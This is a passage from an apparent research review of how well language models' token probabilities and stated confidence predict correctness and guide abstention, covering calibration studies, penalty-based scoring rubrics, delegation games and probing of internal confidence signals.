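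He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, looked at what this training changes. They point out that the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ mixes two things. One is the choice between the options, and the other is whether the reply takes the expected format $F$ at all:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

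The left side is the raw probability from the last section, and the first factor on the right corresponds to the label-normalised one.

He et al. measured a model's inclination to use the answer format separately from its confidence in the answer by writing the labels as "(A)" instead of "A". The model then has to produce an opening bracket before the letter. The bracket's probability measures the inclination to use the format, and the probability of the letter after it measures confidence in the answer. They compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with chat models built on them, using seven tasks.

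Without worked examples, the pretrained models put little probability on the plain letters and so appeared underconfident. Five examples raised that probability, and the confidence became well calibrated. This suggests that the examples in Kadavath and colleagues' prompts helped partly by showing the model how to reply. The chat models readily answered with a letter, but they were overconfident at every size, and worked examples hardly changed that. Normalising over the labels can't help them much, because the labels already hold most of the probability. Reducing their overconfidence takes something like a temperature correction, which changes the relative probabilities of the options.

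He and colleagues also followed two models through their training. A Llama model became more confident at every stage. A Mistral model kept its calibration while it was trained to imitate example replies, then became much more confident when it was trained on preferences between replies. They conclude that training meant to change how a model responds also changes its confidence in its answers, even when the training data have little to do with the questions' subject. Two models are limited evidence for this conclusion, but it is consistent with the higher calibration error of every chat model they tested.

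### Overconfident probabilities can still rank answers

If a model's confidence is 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one, its probabilities are miscalibrated but separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut and colleagues, 2024) tested how well chat models' probabilities separate the two. It covers 14 models and five benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun or blank refers to). Using two prompt wordings, it asked the models almost 600,000 questions in total. It measured confidence as the raw probability of the letter the model chose.

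Most of the models were clearly overconfident. The ten most accurate ones had these averages:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.866 | 0.855 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.784 | 0.817 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.690 | 0.616 |
| Yi 34B | 0.690 | 0.675 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.673 | 0.757 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.672 | 0.599 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.586 | 0.712 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.583 | 0.694 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.569 | 0.635 |
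| Yi 6B | 0.521 | 0.668 |

For these ten models, confidence separated right from wrong answers significantly better than chance in 99 of the 100 combinations of model, benchmark and wording. For the four weakest models, it did so in only 20 of 40. Falcon 7B, the least accurate, had an average AUROC of 0.518, so its confidence separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance.

Across all 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), while calibration error had no significant correlation with accuracy (−0.21). Plaut and colleagues infer that better models will have more informative probabilities but not better calibrated ones. The first claim has good support, although models with similar accuracy can differ widely in AUROC. Mixtral, Yi 34B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR are within two percentage points of one another in accuracy, but their AUROCs range from 0.60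 to 0.76. The second claim has weaker support because, with 14 models, a correlation of −0.21 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.67 to 0.36. Calibration might well improve with accuracy without a sample this small showing it.

The average AUROC also varied by benchmark. It was 0.58 on WinoGrande and between 0.67 and 0.72 on the other four, although the models were no less accurate on WinoGrande. Plaut and colleagues suspect that WinoGrande's deliberately tricky sentences explain the lower AUROC.

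The researchers also used the probabilities to discard answers themselves, rather than having the models abstain. They chose each model's cut-off using only 20 questions whose answers they knew. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a discarded answer scored zero. Discarding raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. When a wrong answer lost only one point, GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing (73.3 to 73.6) because it was usually right.

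Kumaran tested more recent models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) without reasoning and got AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80 for calibrated confidence. These are all below GPT-4 Turbo's 0.855, but the questions were harder. They came from a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question. AUROC depends on the questions as well as the model, so these results neither confirm nor refute the prediction that ranking improves with capability.

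### Rewording, relabelling and reordering

The two prompt wordings in Plaut and colleagues' study gave similar results, but both told the model to reply with a letter and a full stop. Karmakar and Chatterjee varied the prompt more in their audit of small open models. Of their five prompts, one gave a plain instruction, one put the instruction before the question, one added three worked examples, one had no instruction, only "The answer is:", and one asked for step-by-step reasoning. They tested each combination of model, benchmark and prompt on 500 questions.

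For ten models tuned to follow instructions, they took the difference between the best and worst accuracy over the first four prompts:

| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.046 | 0.106 | 0.084 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.048 | 0.188 | 0.096 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.104 | 0.014 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.370 | 0.156 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.568 | 0.260 | 0.916 |

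Mistral-7B's accuracy in judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) varied by 50 percentage points depending on the prompt, while its accuracy on MMLU-Pro barely changed. Model size didn't reliably predict stability, but all ten models had fewer than 8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about larger ones.

Calibration also varied widely between models. On MMLU-Pro, expected calibration error (ECE) from label-normalised probabilities ranged from 0.085 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.497 for Gemma-3-4B. Confidence stated in words was worse calibrated for all five models in this comparison, with an ECE of 0.61 to 0.78, and averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. With one prompt wording, Mistral-7B gave a usable number for only 0.2% of the film reviews. Karmakar and Chatterjee recorded accuracy and calibration but not AUROC, so confidence may still rank answers about equally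 well under all these prompts.

The fifth prompt had the models reason before answering. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge appeared to fall from 0.80 to 0.14 because the scoring program read the first character of each reply, which was usually the start of a word such as "The" or "Let". Taking the answer from the end of the same replies raised measured accuracy to 0.76, and making the models add one final letter raised it to 0.81. A top-option probability taken from the first token would be wrong for the same reason, but the error would be harder to notice because normalising over the labels always produces a plausible number.

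The labels on the answer options also affect accuracy. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to answer with capital letters scored 76.1% on Belebele, a four-option reading test. The same model scored 72.3% with number words as labels, 67.4% with lowercase letters and 59.3% with symbols. A separate model trained with lowercase letters reached only 69.2% with them, so unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the gap. Capital letters probably do better because the model's pretraining text included many exam questions that use them. These results measure accuracy, but the labels probably affect confidence too, because it comes from the same logits.

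The order of the options affects confidence more directly. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B which of two cities has more people, and the model favoured option A. According to their fitted curve, it was equally likely to choose either option when city A had only about 58% of city B's population.

Suppose a model's knowledge of the cities favours the larger one by 2 logits and its bias towards option A adds 0.8 logits to A (both numbers are made up). If the larger city is option A, the logit difference is 2.8 and the confidence is 0.94. If it is option B, the difference is 1.2 and the confidence is 0.77. The model is right in both orders, but its confidence differs by 0.17. If its knowledge favoured the larger city by only 0.5 logits, it would choose A in both orders and be wrong in one of them.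 Averaging the logit difference between the two cities over both orders cancels a constant bias like this, but requires asking each question twice. Option A also came first in the city experiment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias is towards the letter or the position.

### Confidence in an answer or difficulty of a question

A high AUROC may also just reflect differences in question difficulty. Suppose a model gives every easy question a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90% of them right, and gives every hard question 0.4 and gets 40% right. Within each group, right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. On a benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the AUROC is 0.77, because most of the wrong answers are to hard questions. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence only indicates whether a question is easy or hard.

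Kumaran and colleagues therefore used questions whose difficulty they could control. Their main tasks were questions about pictures with two possible answers, such as which of two patches has the stronger contrast. They measured the difference between the two answers' logits, which determines the probability of the top option. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

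They compared the models with an ideal observer from neuroscience, who perceives the true difference $\Delta$ with some random noise $\epsilon$:

$$d = \Delta + \epsilon$$

The observer chooses according to the sign of $d$ and is more confident the further $d$ is from zero. If a model's logit difference works like $d$, both it and the model's choices should shift steadily towards an answer as the evidence for that answer grows. Among equally difficult pictures, answers with a larger logit difference should be right more often. As the questions get easier, confidence should rise on right answers but fall on wrong ones, because noise strong enough to overturn clear evidence seldom pushes $d$ far past zero. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the true difference grows from 0.5 to 2, the average distance of $d$ from zero rises from 1.01 to 2.06 on right answers and falls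 from 0.64 to 0.37 on wrong ones.

A language model has no such noise, because it computes the same logits every time it is given the same picture. Kumaran and colleagues introduced variation by making many pictures that had the same true difference but varied randomly in irrelevant details.

Qwen 2.5 7B met all four predictions on three visual tasks. In the contrast task, predicting whether an answer was right from the true difference alone gave an AUROC of 0.864. Using the logit difference alone gave 0.907, and using both gave 0.926, so confidence carried information beyond difficulty. Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash had mostly similar results, though Gemma 3's confidence on wrong answers to the contrast task stayed flat instead of falling. The researchers left out one task on which Gemma 4 was close to guessing.

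The question about cities most resembles a factual benchmark. Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, and the population ratio poorly predicted its individual choices. But among pairs with similar ratios, Qwen was right more often when the logit difference was larger, and its confidence in wrong answers fell as the ratio grew.

The results were less clear for questions about blurred scenes, such as whether two groups contain the same number of objects. Confidence still predicted correctness beyond the amount of blur, adding 0.029 to 0.072 to the AUROC, but confidence on wrong answers never fell as the pictures got sharper. Kumaran and colleagues regard this as unresolved because nobody knows how blur changes the evidence the model receives. That is reasonable, but it means the strictest prediction can be tested only where the evidence is simple enough to measure, and most benchmark questions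 are more like the blurred scenes. Even where all four predictions hold, the logit difference could measure how strong the evidence is without accounting for how reliable it is, as a true estimate of the chance of being right would.

In a follow-up to the contrast task, the model was told to withdraw any answer that had less than a 60% chance of being right. It withdrew 87.7% of its answers and was right on 99.95% of the rest. Kumaran and colleagues call its choices near-optimal because it mostly withdrew the answers with the smallest logit differences. Its choices agreed with a strict cut-off on 91.6% of trials, although two unrelated rules that each withdrew 87.7% of answers would agree on 78% by chance. But the model set its threshold far too high. Of the answers it withdrew, 91.2% were right, so by the 60% rule it should have kept most of them.

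### Models that reason before they answer

Top-option probability can miss a reasoning model's uncertainty, because that uncertainty is spread over the text the model writes before answering. Suppose such a model makes many attempts at the award question and concludes "Sugeno" in 70% of them and "Tanaka" in 30%. Once it has written its conclusion, the probability of the matching digit (2 for Sugeno, 3 for Tanaka) is close to 100% in either case. Counting the answers over many attempts would recover the 70%, but it takes many times as much compute. Fu's finding that reasoning raises confidence most on wrong answers fits this account.

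Kumaran tried to measure the probabilities before they become so extreme. For SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro he cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length, asked for the model's current answer and recorded the probabilities of the options. He compared the resulting calibrated confidence with verbal confidence in seven tests. The figures are AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers:

| Model | Questions | Token probability | Verbal confidence |
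|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | SuperGPQA-hard | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B | MMLU-Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SuperGPQA-hard | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Verbal confidence did better than token probability in four of the seven comparisons. One of the four used Humanity's Last Exam, which has no answer options, so Kumaran had to derive confidence from the probability of a freely written answer. On multiple-choice questions alone, each measure did better in three comparisons. This is still a marked change from the models that answered immediately, where token probability reached 0.62 to 0.80 and verbal confidence only 0.51 to 0.68. Qwen's token probabilities were hardly better than chance on any of the three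 benchmarks.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because models could see all of their reasoning when they rated their confidence, whereas the token probabilities on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro came from a shortened version. The cut-off point affects the AUROC considerably. On SuperGPQA-hard, a set of difficult graduate-level questions, Gemini had often not settled on an answer 95% of the way through its reasoning, and the AUROC at that point was about 0.52. Kumaran therefore used the end of the reasoning for this benchmark, which raised the AUROC to 0.58 even though the probabilities were much closer to certainty.

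There may be no ideal checkpoint. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports attempts to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations while it reasons. The predictions were right 17.8% of the time at the end of the prompt and 18.1% halfway through the reasoning, both close to chance, and 56.9% just before the line with the answer. The activations therefore revealed little for most of the reasoning, until the model was about to write its answer. Other ways of reading the activations might find the answer earlier, but these results give no reason to expect that a slightly earlier checkpoint would solve the problem.

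Calling top-option probability informative is a modest claim about a particular model, prompt and set of questions. At the lower end of Kumaran's results for models that answer at once, the AUROC was 0.62, which means that in up to 38% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has the higher confidence. That is better than chance and can be useful, as the gains from discarding GPT-3.5 Turbo's least confident answers show. It doesn't imply good calibration, which researchers have to check separately and recheck whenever the prompt changes.

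## Experiments that change the threshold or the cost of a wrong answer

Researchers can tell a model how confident it must be to answer, or tell it the penalty for a wrong answer and let it work out the threshold itself. They can then check whether the model abstains first on the questions where it is least confident, and whether it abstains on the right number of questions. Judging the right number requires a rule for when an ideal model would abstain.

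### The confidence at which answering breaks even

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $k$ points and abstaining earns nothing. If a model's confidence $c$ equals its chance of being right, it can expect $c - (1-c)k$ points from answering. This is more than zero, and so better than abstaining, when

$$c > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. At that confidence, the model gains 0.75 points on average from right answers and loses 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 from wrong ones. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 9 at 90% and a penalty of 100 at 99%.

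The rule also gives the penalty implied by a threshold $t$, which is $t/(1-t)$. When Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o abstain without naming a threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a calibrated confidence of 77%, which implies a penalty of about 3.3. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's indifference point of 74% implies a penalty of 2.9, Qwen's 67.5% implies 2.1 and Gemma's 38% implies 0.6. The prompt did not state a penalty for errors, although it did say that it was better to be safe than sorry. The implied penalties describe how cautiously each model behaved under that prompt, and they are accurate only to the extent that calibrated confidence matches the real chance of being right.

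### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that developers choose between models under roughly these conditions. Most of the popular benchmarks they surveyed mark "I don't know" as wrong. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so a developer selecting by accuracy would choose it, even though it gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, which abstains more, makes far fewer errors. An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), also argued that training and evaluation reward guessing.

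They propose fixing this by stating the scoring in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. In their experiment, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0, and abstaining a credit $t$. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, so a credit of 0.75 creates the same incentives as a penalty of 3. They tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with credits equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. All four models abstained more as the credit rose.

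The table gives accuracy without a rubric, then the score at a penalty of 1, which is simply the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones:

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Score, no rubric | Score, rubric stated | Score, rubric and consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
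| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without the rubric, GPT-5 was right on 49% of the questions, wrong on 44% and abstained on 7%. With the rubric, its score rose to 0.18. Dropping answers at random would have moved the score towards zero, so GPT-5 must have dropped mostly wrong answers, unless the longer prompt also improved its answers.

The models still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers the model gave were right. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but a model with accurate confidence could also score below zero if its threshold for answering were too low.

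The last column shows that the models could have scored higher with the knowledge they had. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This method raised all four models' scores when the rubric was stated. Without a rubric, it lowered their accuracy, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro, which illustrates why developers who compete on accuracy have little reason to adopt the method.

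### Telling a model how sure it must be

In Phase 4, the last part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told each model what confidence threshold to use. They reused the 1,000 multiple-choice questions on which they had already measured each model's confidence without an option to abstain. They instructed the model to silently rate, from 0 to 100, the probability that its answer was right. If the rating was above the threshold, the model was to print the number of its answer. Otherwise it was to print "5", meaning that it wanted advice from an all-knowing "oracle" model. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

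They predicted abstention from the earlier confidence measurements, because a model's option probabilities in Phase 4 already reflect the instruction. Their fitted rule gives the log-odds of abstaining at an instructed threshold $T$ and a calibrated confidence $C$, both in percent. Leaving aside a term for question difficulty, it is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{abstain})}{P(\text{answer})} = \frac{T - (\text{scale}\times C + \text{shift})}{\text{policy temperature}}$$

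The expression in brackets is the indifference threshold, the instructed threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. The scale is how many points this threshold rises for each one-point rise in confidence. The shift moves the threshold up or down by the same amount at every level of confidence. The policy temperature, which is unrelated to temperature scaling, measures how gradually the model changes from answering to abstaining. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1, a shift of 0 and a policy temperature close to 0.

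GPT-4o has a scale of 1.80 and a shift of −97.6. At a confidence of 80%, its indifference threshold is 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%, whereas a model that followed the instructions exactly would switch at 80%. Under the fitted rule, GPT-4o abstains 61% of the time when the instructed threshold is 60%, even though its confidence is 20 points higher. Its policy temperature of 31.0 makes the change very gradual. At the same confidence, the probability of abstaining is 20% at a threshold of 3% and reaches 80% only at a threshold of 89%.

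| Model | Scale | Shift | Policy temperature | Indifference threshold at 80% confidence | Same, at average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% | 43% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% | 70% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% | 62% |

The last column includes the difficulty term at its average value. The term uses the share of 20 attempts on which GPT-4o got the question right, which averages about 0.65. The published indifference thresholds omit the term, which is equivalent to assuming that GPT-4o never got the question right. Including it barely changes the thresholds for GPT-4o (whose coefficient comes from a slightly larger fitted model) and Qwen. It greatly changes the threshold for DeepSeek, whose published threshold looks close to ideal. On a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek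 at 80% confidence would usually answer even when told to abstain below 90%.

Kumaran and colleagues also describe Qwen as answering too readily when its confidence is above 50%, but their fitted parameters imply that it is too cautious at every possible confidence level. With a scale of 1.49 and a shift of −52.3, Qwen's indifference threshold stays below its confidence until confidence reaches about 107%.

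They interpret a scale above 1 as a model giving its own confidence more weight than the instruction. The scale could also exceed 1 because the model's internal estimate varies more than its calibrated confidence. Suppose a model compares the threshold with an internal estimate that runs from 30 to 95 across the questions, while its calibrated confidence runs only from 45 to 80. Each point of calibrated confidence then corresponds to almost two points of the internal estimate. The fitted scale would be 1.86 and the shift −54, even if the model followed the instruction perfectly by its own estimate.

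The models were more likely to abstain when they were less confident, however the parameters are interpreted. Adding confidence to a rule that used only the instructed threshold improved its fit, measured by a pseudo-R² on which 0 means no improvement over a constant guess. The fit rose from 0.105 to 0.241 for GPT-4o and from 0.111 to 0.207 for Qwen. The gains were smaller for DeepSeek (0.092 to 0.128) and Gemma (0.342 to 0.368), though Gemma's abstentions followed the instruction much more closely than the other models' did.

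Gemma's results also depended on the prompt. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 20 paraphrases. Thirteen produced more than 80% abstention at the 100% threshold, and the researchers used the one that produced 100%. Choosing a prompt this way almost guarantees that abstention will rise with the threshold, so the rise is weak evidence. The researchers didn't directly select for a prompt that made Gemma abstain first where it was least confident, so the small contribution of confidence is harder to dismiss.

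### Penalties that hardly changed behaviour

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer and left them to work out the threshold. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost up to 100, and "ABSTAIN" scored 0. The ten models included GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science with answer options) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The models also stated their confidence in each answer.

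Neither stated confidence nor abstention changed much with the penalty. The figures below are averages over penalties of 10 or more, for which the threshold is at least 91%. Agreement is the share of questions on which the model's decision follows the break-even rule, given its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues divide scores by $1+k$ so that they can be compared across penalties. The last column shows the score when the researchers apply the rule to the model's stated confidence themselves.

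| Model and benchmark | Stated confidence | ECE | Agreement | Model's score | Score with rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, GPQA | 0.675 | 0.089 | 0.005 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA | 0.859 | 0.089 | 0.160 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.907 | 0.841 | 0.148 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
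| Qwen3-Next (reasoning), Humanity's Last Exam | 0.935 | 0.816 | 0.492 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The scores put a limit on how often the models abstained. If a model answers a share $A$ of all questions correctly and a share $E$ wrongly, its score is

$$\frac{A-kE}{1+k} = \frac{A+E}{1+k} - E$$

The first term on the right can't be negative, so $E$ is at least as large as the score without its minus sign. GPT-4.1-mini must therefore have given wrong answers to at least 85% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so it abstained on at most 15%.

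GPT-5-nano showed the clearest failure to act on confidence, on GPQA. Its stated confidence was fairly well calibrated and averaged 67.5%, far below the threshold, but its decisions agreed with the rule on only one question in 200. It kept answering even though its stated confidence implied, on average, a one-in-three chance of losing ten points or more.

Other results are harder to interpret. Qwen3-Next agreed with the rule on almost half of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam because it was so overconfident. A model that states 99% confidence in a wrong answer follows the rule by answering at any penalty below 99. The error comes from its confidence, so using that confidence better wouldn't help.

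Wang and colleagues take the gains from applying the rule as evidence that the models' confidence was informative but unused. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, all ten models still scored below zero with the rule applied at these penalties, so they would have done better by always abstaining, which earns zero without using confidence. On GPQA, three models scored above zero, so their confidence was of some use there, but the best score was only 0.007.

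They also tried a prompt that told the models to abstain if their confidence was too low. It made almost no difference, and they conclude that the models have a deep-seated tendency to answer. But both versions of the prompt also told the model to "Provide your best answer" and then state its confidence. A model might well interpret that as a request to answer every question.

### Handing questions to a teammate

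An experimenter can also change the threshold by making abstention more or less valuable. In a game from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), the model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the number the team gets right. The model should therefore delegate whenever its confidence is below the teammate's accuracy. It has to estimate that accuracy from a record of earlier questions in the prompt.

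Ackerman tested 17 models on questions from GPQA and SimpleQA, using a multiple-choice and a short-answer version of each. The models first answered without a teammate. Ackerman then checked whether they kept the questions they had got right when they could delegate to one. A model could do well by delegating questions that merely look hard, so the analysis controlled for features such as subject, length and human ratings of difficulty. For models that return probabilities, it also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

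Many models kept more of the questions they had got right, but the partial correlation (the correlation that remains after these controls) never exceeded 0.3. Correctness is a poor measure of confidence because a model can be confident and wrong, so for models that return probabilities, Ackerman also used entropy, which is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when the options are close to equal. Its partial correlation with delegation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Squaring these correlations shows that correctness accounts for at most 9% of the remaining variation, and entropy for at most about 25%. More recent models generally did better.

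Almost all the models delegated more often when the teammate was more accurate, so they responded to the value of abstaining. But some were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had answered every question in the record correctly, which makes delegating the best choice at any level of confidence. Ackerman suspects that habits from later training make these models reluctant to delegate, and that this may explain GPT-5's weak result.

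### How far the results conflict

Phase 4 and the penalty experiment seem to support opposite conclusions. Part of the difference may be arithmetic. A model told to abstain below 91% only has to compare its confidence with that number, whereas a model told that it loses ten points per error first has to derive the 91%. A model that skipped this step might use its confidence and still abstain equally often at every penalty. But arithmetic probably isn't the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues used credits for abstaining, which are numerically equal to the threshold, and a small test with penalties instead suggested similar performance. They also tested flagship models such as GPT-5, while Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller or cheaper ones. None of these studies compared an explicit threshold with the equivalent penalty on the same models and questions.

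The wording of the prompt may matter more. Under its first Phase 4 prompt, Gemma behaved much like the models in the penalty experiment, even though it had been given the threshold. A paraphrase with the same meaning made it abstain on every question at the 100% threshold. Results from two similar prompts are therefore weak evidence that a lack of abstention comes from a deep-seated tendency. This sensitivity also limits Phase 4, which shows only what models can do under a prompt that gets them to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues also left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of their analyses because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when free to do so. Including it might have made the two sets of results look more alike.

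Phase 4 and the delegation game test whether confidence *affects* the decision, while agreement with the break-even rule tests whether the decision is right. GPT-4o's decisions depend strongly on its confidence but can still agree poorly with the break-even rule. At 80% confidence and a 60% threshold, it should always answer, but by its fitted rule it would do so only 39% of the time. A model that answers everything and always states 99% confidence would agree perfectly with the break-even rule at a penalty of 10, even though it doesn't use its confidence at all.

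Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal probability might match its decisions better than its stated confidence. Phase 4 gives some reason to doubt that the choice of measure explains the difference. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention there, and for Gemma it did so better than calibrated confidence. A better measure also couldn't explain much about models that answer nearly every question, because their decisions hardly vary.

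## Probing and steering internal signals of abstention

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence affects abstention by steering Gemma 3 27B along what they call a confidence direction. Its abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. They built that direction from prompts that already offered the option to abstain, so it may have contained an inclination to abstain as well as confidence.

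For the award question, the internal signal could be a belief that "Sugeno" is correct, a readiness to stand by that answer, or a general disposition to decline. The readiness might be high for reasons that have little to do with the truth, and the disposition would also affect ambiguous questions and dangerous requests. Probes can show which of the three a model's activations contain, and steering with differently built vectors can show which of them affect the decision to abstain.

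### The last token before the answer

Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma at the colon of "Answer:", the last token before the model replies. They also fitted linear probes at this token, using the prompts from the first part of their study, which didn't mention abstention. One probe predicted calibrated confidence and the other verbal confidence, and both worked best at layer 37. In the table, R² is the share of the variation between questions that a probe accounts for, on questions outside its training set:

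| Predicted quantity | R² from activations | Gain over using the other confidence measure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Subtracting the gain from the full R² leaves 0.13 and 0.12, so each measure alone accounts for about an eighth of the variation in the other. The activations contain information about both. Adding the other confidence measure to a probe that already uses the activations improves its prediction by less than 0.003.

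Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has one rich internal representation of confidence, and that each measure captures only part of it. The result for calibrated confidence is partly guaranteed, because that measure comes from the final state at this token. The result for verbal confidence is more surprising, because the model hasn't yet given an answer or rated one. But a vector of thousands of numbers can hold two unrelated estimates, and the small overlap between the measures fits that explanation at least as well as it fits a single representation.

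The information seems to arise when the model reads the options. At the last token of the question, before the options, R² was close to zero for both measures.

A probe for correctness did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence. Whatever the probe detected beyond the two confidence measures hardly predicted abstention (AUROC 0.51). These results therefore give no sign that the activations hold better information about correctness that the model uses when it abstains. If a belief about correctness drives Gemma's abstentions, that belief is about as inaccurate as the model's output probabilities.

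### The first token after the answer

Kumaran placed his probes one step later, at the token right after the answer, because his earlier work on Gemma 3 had indicated that the state there helps to produce verbal confidence. He gave Gemma 4 31B 2,000 SimpleQA questions, each followed by the answer that the model had chosen before. One probe predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other whether the model would withdraw it when a later prompt offered that choice. Nothing in the first prompt mentioned withdrawing answers. He also ran the analysis on Gemma 3 27B:

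| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Later decision, from activations (AUROC) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Later decision, from stated and calibrated confidence | about 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Correctness, from activations (AUROC) | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Correctness, from stated and calibrated confidence | about 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Cosine between the two probe directions | −0.01 | −0.025 |

A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. Kumaran concludes that the state after the answer mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit. On his account, the model first picks an answer from the evidence for each option, then evaluates that answer. The result is more closely related to the model's later behaviour than to whether the answer is correct. Verbal confidence expresses part of this evaluation.

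The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 isn't strong evidence for this account by itself. Suppose a model has only a poor estimate of correctness, with an AUROC of 0.66, and abstains whenever the estimate is below a cut-off. A probe that recovered the estimate perfectly would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.66 and abstention with an AUROC of 1, even if the model had no separate readiness to commit. Abstention is easier to predict because the model computes that decision itself, while the correctness of "Sugeno" depends on facts the model may not have learned. Kumaran makes the same point about his behavioural results, in which verbal confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness. There he removes the part of verbal confidence that calibrated confidence can account for, but the comparison of the two probes includes no such step.

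The right angle between the directions is more informative, because in this imagined model one direction would predict both outcomes. However, two arbitrary directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Gemma 4's abstentions also had very little to do with correctness. It withdrew 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy on the remaining questions only from 57.8% to 58.6%. Since the two outcomes were nearly unrelated, the directions that predict them should be nearly unrelated too.

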